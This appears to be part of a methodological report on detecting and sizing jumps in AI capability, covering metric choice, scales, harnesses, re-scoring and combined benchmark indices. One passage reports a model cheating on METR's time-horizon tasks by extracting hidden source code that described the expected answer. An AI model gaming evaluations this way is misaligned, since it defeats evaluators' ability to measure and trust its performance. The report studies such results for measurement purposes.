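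The jump also became less abrupt when Schaeffer and colleagues kept exact-match scoring but generated more test questions. With the larger test sets, every model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. Some abilities that had seemed absent were present but too weak for a small test to detect.

The team also surveyed published results from BIG-bench. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence by the breakthroughness formula. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a researcher's hand-labelled list appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grade. That percentage would mean less if most tasks used those two scores anyway, though BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways. A few apparent jumps could also be due to luck, because more than 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families make some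 88,000 combinations.

Multiple-choice grade gives a model one point if it assigns the correct option a higher probability than any other, and zero otherwise. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% therefore changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, a continuous alternative, is in this case the squared difference between 1 and the correct option's probability, so it falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, LaMDA's jumps disappeared. Even with multiple-choice grade, the average score on a whole test jumps only if many questions switch from 0 to 1 at about the same model size. If they switch at different sizes, the average rises gradually.

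Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues changed the scoring to create apparent jumps in image tasks where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the reconstructions whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly for some cutoffs. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved smoothly when scored on individual characters, but seemed to improve suddenly when scored on whether they got a whole set right.

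A sharp curve on a thresholded metric is therefore weak evidence of a sharp change inside the model, but it isn't evidence against one. Schaeffer and colleagues say that large language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their claim concerns some of the examples others had reported.

### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Wei and colleagues had already tried giving partial credit by rescoring three tasks in which models write out an answer. They used every metric BIG-bench provided, and the jumps appeared on every metric. However, some of those metrics can themselves change abruptly. BLEU, for example, combines the shares of matching runs of one, two, three and four words so that if any share is zero, the whole score is zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a perfect three-word answer can therefore score zero because it contains no run of four words. Their simulations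 show that a version of ROUGE, another partial-credit metric, also falls sharply when errors become slightly more common.

Wei and colleagues also argued that partial credit can't explain emergence on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right. That is true, but multiple-choice grade has its own threshold. Their stronger evidence is LaMDA's loss. On the three written-answer tasks for which they plotted it, the loss improved at every size but had a visible bend where exact match or BLEU began to rise sharply.

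*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saved a copy roughly every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 datasets. Performance improved from the start on eight datasets. The other four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. All three models stayed at chance level on these four until their loss on the training text had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

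Du and colleagues still found the turning point when they replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The Brier score improved earlier because the models became less confident in wrong answers, without getting better at finding right ones. Until the turning point, they scored no better than 0.75 (lower is better), which is what a model gets by giving each of four options 25%. Part of LaMDA's smooth improvement on the Brier score could have the same cause.

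Du and colleagues found that once performance started to rise, it rose gradually, so the curve has a bend rather than a leap. The prior rate in this case is close to zero, so an event rule needs the safeguards against slow trends even on a continuous metric.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for some of the flat stretches. They tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks and grouped the questions by difficulty. On hard questions, performance first got worse with scale and later improved. On easy questions, it improved, got worse and then improved again. The changes in the two groups roughly cancelled out during the flat stretch, and overall performance rose steeply once both were improving.

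One hard question asks which way heat does not flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the smaller models gave the correct option a probability of 18% and the option that would be right without the "not" 29%. They had learned to recognise the familiar physics statement but not to account for the negation. If many questions are like this, accuracy can stay flat even while models are learning a good deal.

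Wu and Lo used their own continuous score, which depends only on the probability assigned to the correct option. On this score, performance on a BIG-bench Persian question-answering task improved smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but performance on MMLU and a BIG-bench arithmetic task still rose sharply. The cancelling-out explanation is less well supported than the sharp rises. Wu and Lo ranked the questions by how models below the threshold had answered them, so some of the difference between the groups could come from sorting noisy results. They also placed the threshold by eye, and they warn that the pattern may not hold for every emergent task.

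Wu and Lo also question edit distance, the score that made GPT-3's arithmetic look smooth. On a BIG-bench task of unscrambling words, edit distance improved at first and then levelled off, while exact match showed emergence. Edit distance barely separated easy questions from hard ones and was only weakly related to whether the model found the word. It can also mislead in arithmetic. If the correct sum is 7,342, then 7,341 and 1,342 each have one wrong digit, though the first is off by 1 and the second by 6,000. A continuous metric is useful for checking a jump only if a better score means the model is closer to doing the task.

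Chance in training is another possible source of jumps, and its effect can also remain when the metric changes. Zhao and colleagues trained models from hundreds of random starting points and found that models of the same size often fell into two clusters, one that could add numbers longer than any in training and one that largely couldn't. The two clusters remained when they replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer. That score is continuous but still harsh, since one bad token determines the result.

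Their experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models is more convincing on this point. They took a model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values, and trained it further on news articles and MMLU questions, using 80 random starts. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, some of the resulting models scored close to 0% and others at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The loss on the correct answers also formed clusters, and a single-peaked distribution would produce so clear a split less than 0.1% of the time. The low-scoring models mostly failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so part of what appeared suddenly was the ability to use that format. A version with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture, consistently scored around 25% or higher.

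On the addition task, the most common result across starting points jumped at a certain model size, while the average result and the share of successful runs mostly rose more gradually. Two successive models could therefore score very differently even though the chance of success had risen only slightly. The models tested were small or partly reset, and nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times, so it is unclear how much this kind of luck affects a record series.

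*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys this literature and concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all of them. It proposes testing for emergence by looking inside the model for a compact mechanism that explains the ability and changes the behaviour when researchers alter it. By that standard, an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and researchers have yet to examine most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued. The standard is sensible for a theory of emergence but impractical for a list of past events, because it would require access to the internals of every model in the record series.

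### Smooth in size but sudden in time

Most of these studies plot performance against a measure of scale, such as parameters or training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), whereas a backtest plots it against time. The two curves have the same shape only if the scale of the best model grows at a steady rate, but developers release large models at irregular intervals.

Suppose Schaeffer and colleagues' formula holds exactly, with ten-token answers and α = −0.5, and the largest models in four successive years have relative sizes of 1, 1.5, 2.25 and 19. Their accuracy is 11%, 16%, 23% and 60%, and their number of wrong tokens per answer is 2.0, 1.7, 1.4 and 0.5. The last model is 5.3 years ahead of trend in accuracy and still 1.9 years ahead in wrong tokens. Performance changes smoothly with size, but anyone following the field would have seen a jump in the fourth year on either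 score.

A backtest should count that event. An indicator that tracked the construction of large data centres might well have warned of it, and excluding the event as a "mirage" would record a correct warning as a false alarm. The continuous score still shows that a good part of the jump's apparent size comes from the thresholded metric.

Conversely, an ability that appears abruptly as model size increases can reach the field gradually. The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, as Wei and colleagues stress. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Training models to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Emergence thresholds in parameters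 therefore can't be converted into dates. The dates have to come from the record series, which shows when the best available score changed.

### When only the finished task counts

For many purposes, people want to know whether a system can do the whole job, and the threshold is then part of what they are trying to measure. A program with one wrong line, for example, may not run at all. Thresholded metrics are therefore not inherently more misleading than continuous ones.

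The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Network defenders have good reason to treat a finished attack as a different kind of event from one that stops halfway.

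If the steps are independent and equally hard, a model that succeeds at each with probability q finishes with probability q³². To finish 30% of the time it needs

q = 0.30^(1/32) ≈ 0.963,

or about 96% success per step. At 90% per step it would finish only 3% of the time. A gain of six percentage points in reliability is therefore enough to turn a rare success into a fairly regular one.

If an attempt ends at the first step that the model fails, and q is the success rate per step, the average number of completed steps is q + q² + … + q³². This equals Opus 4.6's average of 16 when q is about 0.953, and a model with that reliability would finish 22% of its attempts. Reading the average as a 50% success rate per step would wrongly give it about one chance in four billion of finishing. On these assumptions the two models differ by only one percentage point per step, and ten attempts are far too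 few to tell 22% from 30%.

The steps of a real attack probably aren't equally hard, so these assumptions may be badly wrong. If every attempt stalled at one difficult step halfway through, the average would also be 16 steps, but the model would never finish. If half the attempts finished and the other half failed before completing a step, the average would again be 16. The same average is therefore consistent with finishing rates from 0% to 50%, so we can't tell how large the jump was by comparing one model's average with another model's finishing rate.

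The 3 successes in 10 attempts also give only a rough estimate of the finishing rate. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a success rate of 92% to 99% per step. A model with a true finishing rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time, so the date on which a thresholded metric first rises above zero depends partly on how many attempts the evaluators make.

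### Scoring each candidate twice

The best policy for an event rule is probably to score every candidate episode on one thresholded and one continuous metric and report both sizes. The next table gives both sizes for three invented cases with ten-token answers. The first is the steady progress from the start of this section, and the second is the model that was much larger than its predecessors. In the third, p rises from 0.20 to 0.25 to 0.30 in successive years, then jumps to 0.60.

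| Case | Years ahead in accuracy | Years ahead in wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 8.2 | 0 |
| Much larger model | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Early leap | No visible jump | 5.0 |

A rule that used only accuracy would count the later steady progress as a jump and miss the early leap. The leap cuts wrong tokens from 7 to 4 per answer, but expected accuracy is still only 0.6% afterward, so a test of 100 questions would most likely score zero. If p, the chance that each token is correct, then rose by 0.10 a year, accuracy would reach 35% three years later. An alarm shortly before the leap would therefore be well timed if the jump is dated by wrong tokens, but about three years early if it is dated by accuracy.

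The researcher should choose the score that decides whether the event goes on the list based on what the indicator is meant to warn about. An indicator of underlying progress, such as the loss on held-out text, is best tested against jumps in the continuous score. The thresholded score is the natural choice for an indicator of when systems become able to finish dangerous or valuable tasks. The researcher should make this choice, like the rest of the event rule, before looking at the alarms.

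Choosing a continuous metric requires the same care. The share of steps completed suits a long task if evaluators count steps the same way for every model. The probability of the correct option suits a multiple-choice test if the researcher also checks that it exceeds chance. For written answers, edit distance may not measure anything that matters, as Wu and Lo found with scrambled words.

For many past events, only the thresholded score exists. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore GPT-3 because OpenAI let outsiders query it, and LaMDA because its BIG-bench outputs were public, but they couldn't rescore Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Where nobody kept the outputs and the model is no longer available, the list should mark the continuous score as missing. Estimating it with p^L would assume that mistakes are independent, and if they aren't, the error could decide whether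 the event counts as an episode.

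## Choosing what is measured, on what scale and under what conditions

After deciding between a thresholded and a continuous score, a researcher still has to choose the scale to plot it on, the exact quantity to record and the conditions the test must meet. Each choice can change the size of a jump severalfold.

### AlexNet on three scales

ImageNet was an annual competition, starting in 2010, in which research teams wrote programs to label photographs. The best program mislabelled 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this result 3, 4 or 6 years ahead of trend, depending on whether one plots the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal. The reciprocal is the average number of images a program labels per mistake.

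| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain in 2011 | Gain in 2012 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of error rate (base 2) | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 |
| Images per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

For the raw error rate, for example, the calculation is 9.4 / 2.4 − 1 = 2.9.

Extending the three trends by a year gives nearly the same expected error rate for 2012 (23.4%, 23.6% and 23.8%), and AlexNet's 16.4% was about 7 points below all three. The trends diverge more over longer extrapolations. The raw error trend would have reached 16.4% about four years after 2011, while the reciprocal trend would have taken almost seven years.

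The raw error rate is a sensible scale if every percentage point matters equally, as it does for a company that pays someone to correct each wrong label. But it is a poor guide to future progress, because a fall of 2.4 points a year would bring the error rate to zero by 2022 and below zero after that. AI Impacts also expects cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% to be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

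The logarithm suits a field that removes a constant share of its remaining mistakes each year (8.5% in this case), which could happen if each new technique fixed a similar fraction of the failures its predecessors had left. The reciprocal suits someone who needs long runs without a mistake, in a field where the average run grows by a constant amount each year. At that pace, doubling the run from its 2011 length, which means halving the error rate, would take about 12 years, and doubling it again would take another 24. On the logarithmic scale, every halving takes about 8 years. AlexNet looks furthest ahead on the reciprocal scale because the trend on that scale implies the slowest progress.

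AI Impacts considers the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate more plausible scales than the raw rate, but the data can't show which is right, because there are only two earlier points and two points lie on a straight line on any scale. With five or six earlier records, a researcher could choose the scale on which those records, excluding the suspected jump, come closest to a straight line. With fewer, it is probably best to use the scale from an older benchmark of the same kind, or to report the range of results across all the scales. With a five-year threshold, AlexNet would count as an episode only on the reciprocal scale.

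### Floors and ceilings

A percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, so the same improvement in a model moves the score less near either end. One way to undo this compression is to plot log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. AlexNet is 3.7 years ahead on that scale.

Suppose the log-odds of the best model's score rise by exactly 1 every year, giving yearly scores of 1.8%, 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9%, 50%, 73.1% and 88.1%. Progress in log-odds is steady, but the fourth score is about 2 years ahead of a straight line fitted to the first three, because percentage scores rise slowly near 0% and then speed up. Exact-match scoring produces similar artificial jumps.

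The opposite error occurs near the ceiling. If the log-odds rise by 3 in the eighth year, which is three years of progress in one, the score goes from 88.1% to 99.3%. That gain of 11 points is below the previous average of 14 a year, so the largest advance in the series looks like a slight slowdown.

Some benchmarks have a ceiling well below 100% because part of the test is impossible. ExploitGym asks models to turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks, but its developers estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow the required kind of attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore treats 65% as a perfect score. If a model raised the record from 55% to 62%, its log-odds would rise by 0.3 without this correction and by 1.3 with it. Multiple-choice tests have a raised floor, because models can guess. Where both limits are known, a researcher can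 use

adjusted score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

before taking log-odds.

No scale can recover information that the test doesn't collect. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark of 1,000 equally difficult questions is very sensitive to small differences between models, but only within a narrow range of ability. Spreading the questions over many levels of difficulty widens that range but makes the result at any one level noisier. An event rule should therefore exclude jumps that start or end too near the benchmark's floor or ceiling, perhaps outside 5% to 95% of the adjusted range, unless another benchmark confirms them.

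### The tallest structure ever and the tallest still standing

Metrics that sound almost identical can give jumps of very different sizes. In AI Impacts' data, the Eiffel Tower of 1889 is about 10,000 years ahead of trend among the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead among the tallest structures existing at the time.

The tower's height and the previous record, set by the Washington Monument in 1884, are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the prior rate of progress. If both trends are straight lines, the gain equals about 10,005 years of progress on one metric and 59 on the other, which means the prior rates differ by a factor of about 170.

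The height of the tallest structure ever built can't fall, and it had barely risen since the pyramids when the Washington Monument was completed. The monument is more than 100 years ahead of trend on this measure, but not notably ahead when the measure is the tallest structure standing at the time. The height of the tallest standing structure can fall, because buildings collapse or burn down, and builders then set new records from a lower level. Three cathedrals, completed in 1569, 1874 and 1876, are each more than 100 years ahead of trend on this second measure, though all three were shorter than the all-time record.

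Narrowing the category also creates jumps. The Singer Building of 1908 and the Metropolitan Life Tower of 1909 were each more than 300 years ahead of the trend in building height. Neither counts as a jump in structure height, because the Eiffel Tower was already taller.

AI records involve similar choices. A researcher can track the best model ever tested or the best one that the public can still use. The researcher can also include all models or only those that anyone can download. A model that sets a record in the narrower group may be well behind the overall record.

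Even the 50% and 80% time horizons can move in opposite directions. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and reads both horizons from it. If h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve,

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improves the model's record. Its 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than 2 hours. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve of success rate against task length, and removing them makes it steeper. A backtest therefore has to fix the success rate in advance. The 80% horizon seems better for indicating when people can rely on AI agents, and the 50% horizon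 for indicating what agents can sometimes do.

### When the test changes

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by having them play each other on standard hardware. Its top rating rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, except for a jump in 2008 that was four years ahead of trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes the jump to the association moving some programs to a much faster computer at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place.

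Other rating lists help separate the two causes, because they also recorded a large jump at about that time but did not change their hardware. The jump was larger on the Swedish list by roughly 120 points, the amount its average program gained when the hardware changed. So the new program did cause a jump, but the hardware change made it look larger on the Swedish list.

With language models, the choice of harness can matter even more. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see and remember. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Both results appeared on the same day. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only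 the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its models.

Many people compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain is still very large, but it is 55 points instead of 92. The other 37 points come from the harness.

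Subtracting a fixed amount for the harness wouldn't work either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar change for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Retaining the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, an increase of 1.4 in log-odds. For Astra at its maximum reasoning setting, the better harness raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%, an increase of 3.7. The two comparisons used different sets of games, but a correction based on Sol would clearly be too small for Astra.

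Log-odds are also unreliable this close to the ceiling. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at one reasoning setting and 99.9% at another. That difference of 1.3 percentage points is 2.7 in log-odds, almost as large as the 3.0 between Sol and Astra, which are from different generations, with the Standard harness.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both the Standard harness, to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter, to reflect more closely what customers can get from a model. A record series could use either, as long as all its scores come from the same harness.

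Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
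|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours, so Sol did not set a record under the usual rule. If the cheating counts as success, Sol's horizon is more than 22 times that of Opus 4.6, a gain equal to about 19 months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It believes, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

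### Past scores that change later

Evaluators sometimes correct a calculation after publishing the results. Until 3 March 2026, METR's formula contained a term that penalised steep curves, which made the fitted curves too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the term lowered recent values by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress at the same doubling time, and had less effect on older ones. Comparing a new model's corrected horizon with its predecessor's uncorrected one would understate the gain by up to that much.

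Correcting faulty questions has a similar effect, and Epoch AI has had to do this with FrontierMath. Suppose a benchmark has 50 questions, ten of which have wrong answer keys. One model solves 24 of the 40 sound questions and its successor solves 32. They score 48% and 64% on the original benchmark, a gain of 16 points, and 60% and 80% after the developers remove the faulty questions, a gain of 20 points. A table that compares the first model's original score with its successor's corrected score shows a gain of 32 points.

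For example, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduces a larger set of tasks and reports the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on both the old and new sets. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks (289 minutes against 138) and 1.5 times on the new ones (320 against 214). Comparing GPT-5's old value with Opus 4.5's new one gives a 2.3-fold gain, which is larger than the gain on either set.

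The safest rule is to measure a jump only between scores produced with the same tasks, harness, scoring and calculation. When evaluators publish a revision, the researcher should either replace the whole series or keep the old one intact, and note which version the event list uses.

That requires someone to retest the old models, which isn't always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier data, partly because some were no longer available. When models can't be retested, a researcher can splice the two series by estimating how those models would have scored under the new conditions. This requires several models of similar ability that have scores under both the old and new conditions, and the adjustment should be the median change in their scores. The chess jump meets this requirement because the Swedish association rated many programs before and after the hardware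 change, and the other lists confirm the adjustment.

METR's time horizon estimates show how splicing can go wrong. When METR moved to new testing software without changing the tasks, its estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Random variation may explain part of this, but evidently no single factor converts the old estimates to the new ones. The larger set of tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon much more than that of Opus 4.5. A splice based on GPT-5 alone would differ from one based on Opus 4.5 alone by about two months of progress. That error is tolerable for most candidates if the minimum size for an episode is six months, but not if it is three.

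If too few models overlap, or their changes vary too much, the old series should end and a new one should begin. The new series needs at least two records of its own before it can produce an episode.

Results like Sol's time horizon need different treatment, since the uncertainty is about what counts as success. If some defensible scoring rules put an event above the size threshold and others put it below, the researcher should mark the event as undecided. The backtest should then leave out any alarm that only this event could confirm. Otherwise, whether the alarm counts as a hit or a false alarm would depend on how cheating is scored, which has nothing to do with the indicator.

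### How a combined index puts models on one scale

The ECI reduces the dependence on any single test by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles item response theory. This is a statistical framework that explains test answers by the ability of the person and the difficulty of the question. Ho and colleagues apply the idea to models and whole benchmarks, with the equation

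score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are more similar in difficulty. A model's expected score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and a model scores 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. Its capability is then 1 unit above the easier test's difficulty and 1 unit below the harder test's, so the tests are 2 units apart in difficulty. If a second model took only the easier test, a third took only the harder one, and both scored 50%, the third is 2 units more capable than the second.

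Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The equation fits equally well if one adds the same number to every capability and difficulty, or stretches the whole scale and flattens the slopes to match. The team therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI uses a different scaling for the published index. The arbitrary choice of scale does not affect years ahead of trend when the trend is linear, because stretching the scale changes the gain and the prior rate by the same factor.

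Ordinary item response theory uses the result on every question. Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score, because question-level results are often unavailable. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves therefore roughly doubles its weight in the index without adding any data.

### Wide errors at the frontier

A record-setting model is more capable than all those before it, so it tends to score close to the maximum on most existing benchmarks. In the equation, a small change in capability changes the score by α × s × (1 − s) times that amount, where s is the current score. With a slope (α) of 1, an error of 2 percentage points in the score shifts the capability estimate by 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08 units at a score of 50%, and by 0.02 / 0.0475 = 0.42 units at 95%. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, so the same error equals less than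 two months of progress at 50% and about nine months at 95%.

Harder benchmarks help only if the fit can determine how hard they are. Most models score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result. If a new model scores 50% on one of them, its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty under the equation, but neither value is known. Both have to be estimated from the model's results on easier tests, where it may be near the ceiling, and from any weaker models that managed a measurable score on the hard one.

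Epoch AI puts o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, at 142.67, with a 90% interval from 140.92 to 143.72. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 153.99 and an interval from 151.54 to 158.38, which is more than twice as wide. The upper end is 4.4 points above the estimate, or almost four months of progress at 14 points a year. Not every record has an interval this wide, but one that does can easily hide a jump of a few months. Anthropic's own version of the index had the same difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report, most of the benchmarks were below that model's level.

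An index score may therefore change after other models take the hard benchmarks. A researcher who wants a stable list should wait until several models have measurable scores on tests at the new record's level, or add the interval to the event rule, for example by requiring its lower end to lie above the trend.

### Which benchmarks go into the index

Ho and colleagues checked how much their results depend on the mix of benchmarks by dropping some at random, 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64. The long-run trend is therefore fairly stable, but a jump depends on the positions of individual models, which are less certain.

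The choice of benchmarks affects the size of a jump partly because models have different strengths. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on the coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An index with many coding benchmarks would therefore tend to enlarge a jump by a Claude model, and one with many image benchmarks would tend to shrink it.

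Developers may also train for the benchmarks they report. Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers had reported and once from benchmarks that none of them had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to between two and three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The effect of choosing what to measure is clearest when an index covers one domain. Anthropic had described Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. To check this, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). If the minimum size is six months,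 Mythos Preview would be an episode and GPT-5.5 would not, although the interval for Mythos Preview extends well below the minimum.

The way these models were tested had hidden the difference between them. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April 2026. Many of the benchmarks in the first comparisons were also nearly saturated. The gap became clear only after researchers released harder tests, including ExploitGym. A list compiled before then might well have omitted the event.

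Most benchmarks in this index measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in this skill, but is much less sure about vulnerability discovery, which means finding the flaws, because no unsaturated benchmark tests it on source code.

Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Increased spending, rather than a jump in capability, could account for much of this rise, because Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software with Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that several AI tools had reportedly already scanned, the model found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false positives. Epoch AI thinks that earlier models were already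 very good at finding flaws, and that the new one improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

The same release is therefore a probable episode in exploit development and an undecided case in vulnerability discovery. However, Epoch AI built its cyber index after Anthropic had announced a leap. A researcher who builds indices only after such announcements will mostly find jumps in the domains that developers advertise, and would wrongly count an alarm before an unadvertised jump in biology, for example, as false. To avoid this, the researcher should choose the domains in advance and calculate the same kind of index for each, including those in which nobody has claimed a leap.

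## Choosing the earlier trend

Two researchers who agree on the metric, scale and test conditions can still find different jumps in the same scores, because each has to decide what the earlier trend was. They have to choose the shape of the curve and how far back the baseline window reaches. They also have to choose whether to use every earlier record or only the first and last, whose models to include, and how soon a period of faster progress counts as the new trend.

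AI Impacts chooses the earlier trend mostly by researcher judgement and reconsiders the choice at each new record. For example, if a trend was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then steep, the researcher may compare a 1992 record with a straight line starting in 1967 rather than an exponential curve starting in 1900. A sensible person would have updated this way at the time, but the method is hard to turn into a mechanical rule.

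### Warships on two curves

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) follows the Royal Navy's largest line-of-battle ships from 1637 to 1876. The group's usual method fits a straight line until about 1800 and an exponential curve afterwards. Measured against that trend, tonnage (a measure of cargo capacity calculated from length and width) has eleven jumps equal to 10 to 100 years of progress, and displacement (the ship's weight) has six. Measured against a hyperbolic curve, neither has any.

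For tonnage, the hyperbola is

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3),

where c and d are constants. This means that 1/tonnage³ falls in a straight line. It reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. Tonnage on this curve doubles whenever the time left before 1869 shrinks to an eighth, so it doubles between 1805 and 1861, again by 1868, and again in the next ten and a half months.

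The hyperbola passes every possible ship size by 1869, so a ship can be ahead of that trend by at most the number of years between its launch and 1869. HMS Warrior, an iron-hulled warship of 1860, is 77 years ahead of the exponential trend but nine years ahead of the hyperbola. For the civilian steamship Great Eastern of 1858, the figures are 416 years and 11. With a ten-year threshold, no ship launched in 1860 could count as a jump against the hyperbola, whatever its size.

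Neither curve does well in a rough check against later ships. No ship exceeded the Great Eastern's gross tonnage until 1901. The hyperbola implied that ships would reach that size by 1869, and the exponential trend implied the 2270s. The hyperbola came much closer, but it gives no useful predictions for ships after 1869. AI Impacts also justified the hyperbola's shape by noting that 1/tonnage³ looks fairly straight in data that included the ships whose jumps were in question.

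The jumps found in record times for travelling around the world also depend on the trend chosen. *Discontinuous Progress* finds about four by extrapolating in straight lines, although the natural fit is closer to a hyperbolic or exponential curve. The first circumnavigation by plane, in 1931, is 11 or 40.5 years ahead of the trend, depending on the model. The first cosmonaut's flight is only one year off in one of the models, but that model later predicts negative travel times.

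### How a flexible curve absorbs a jump

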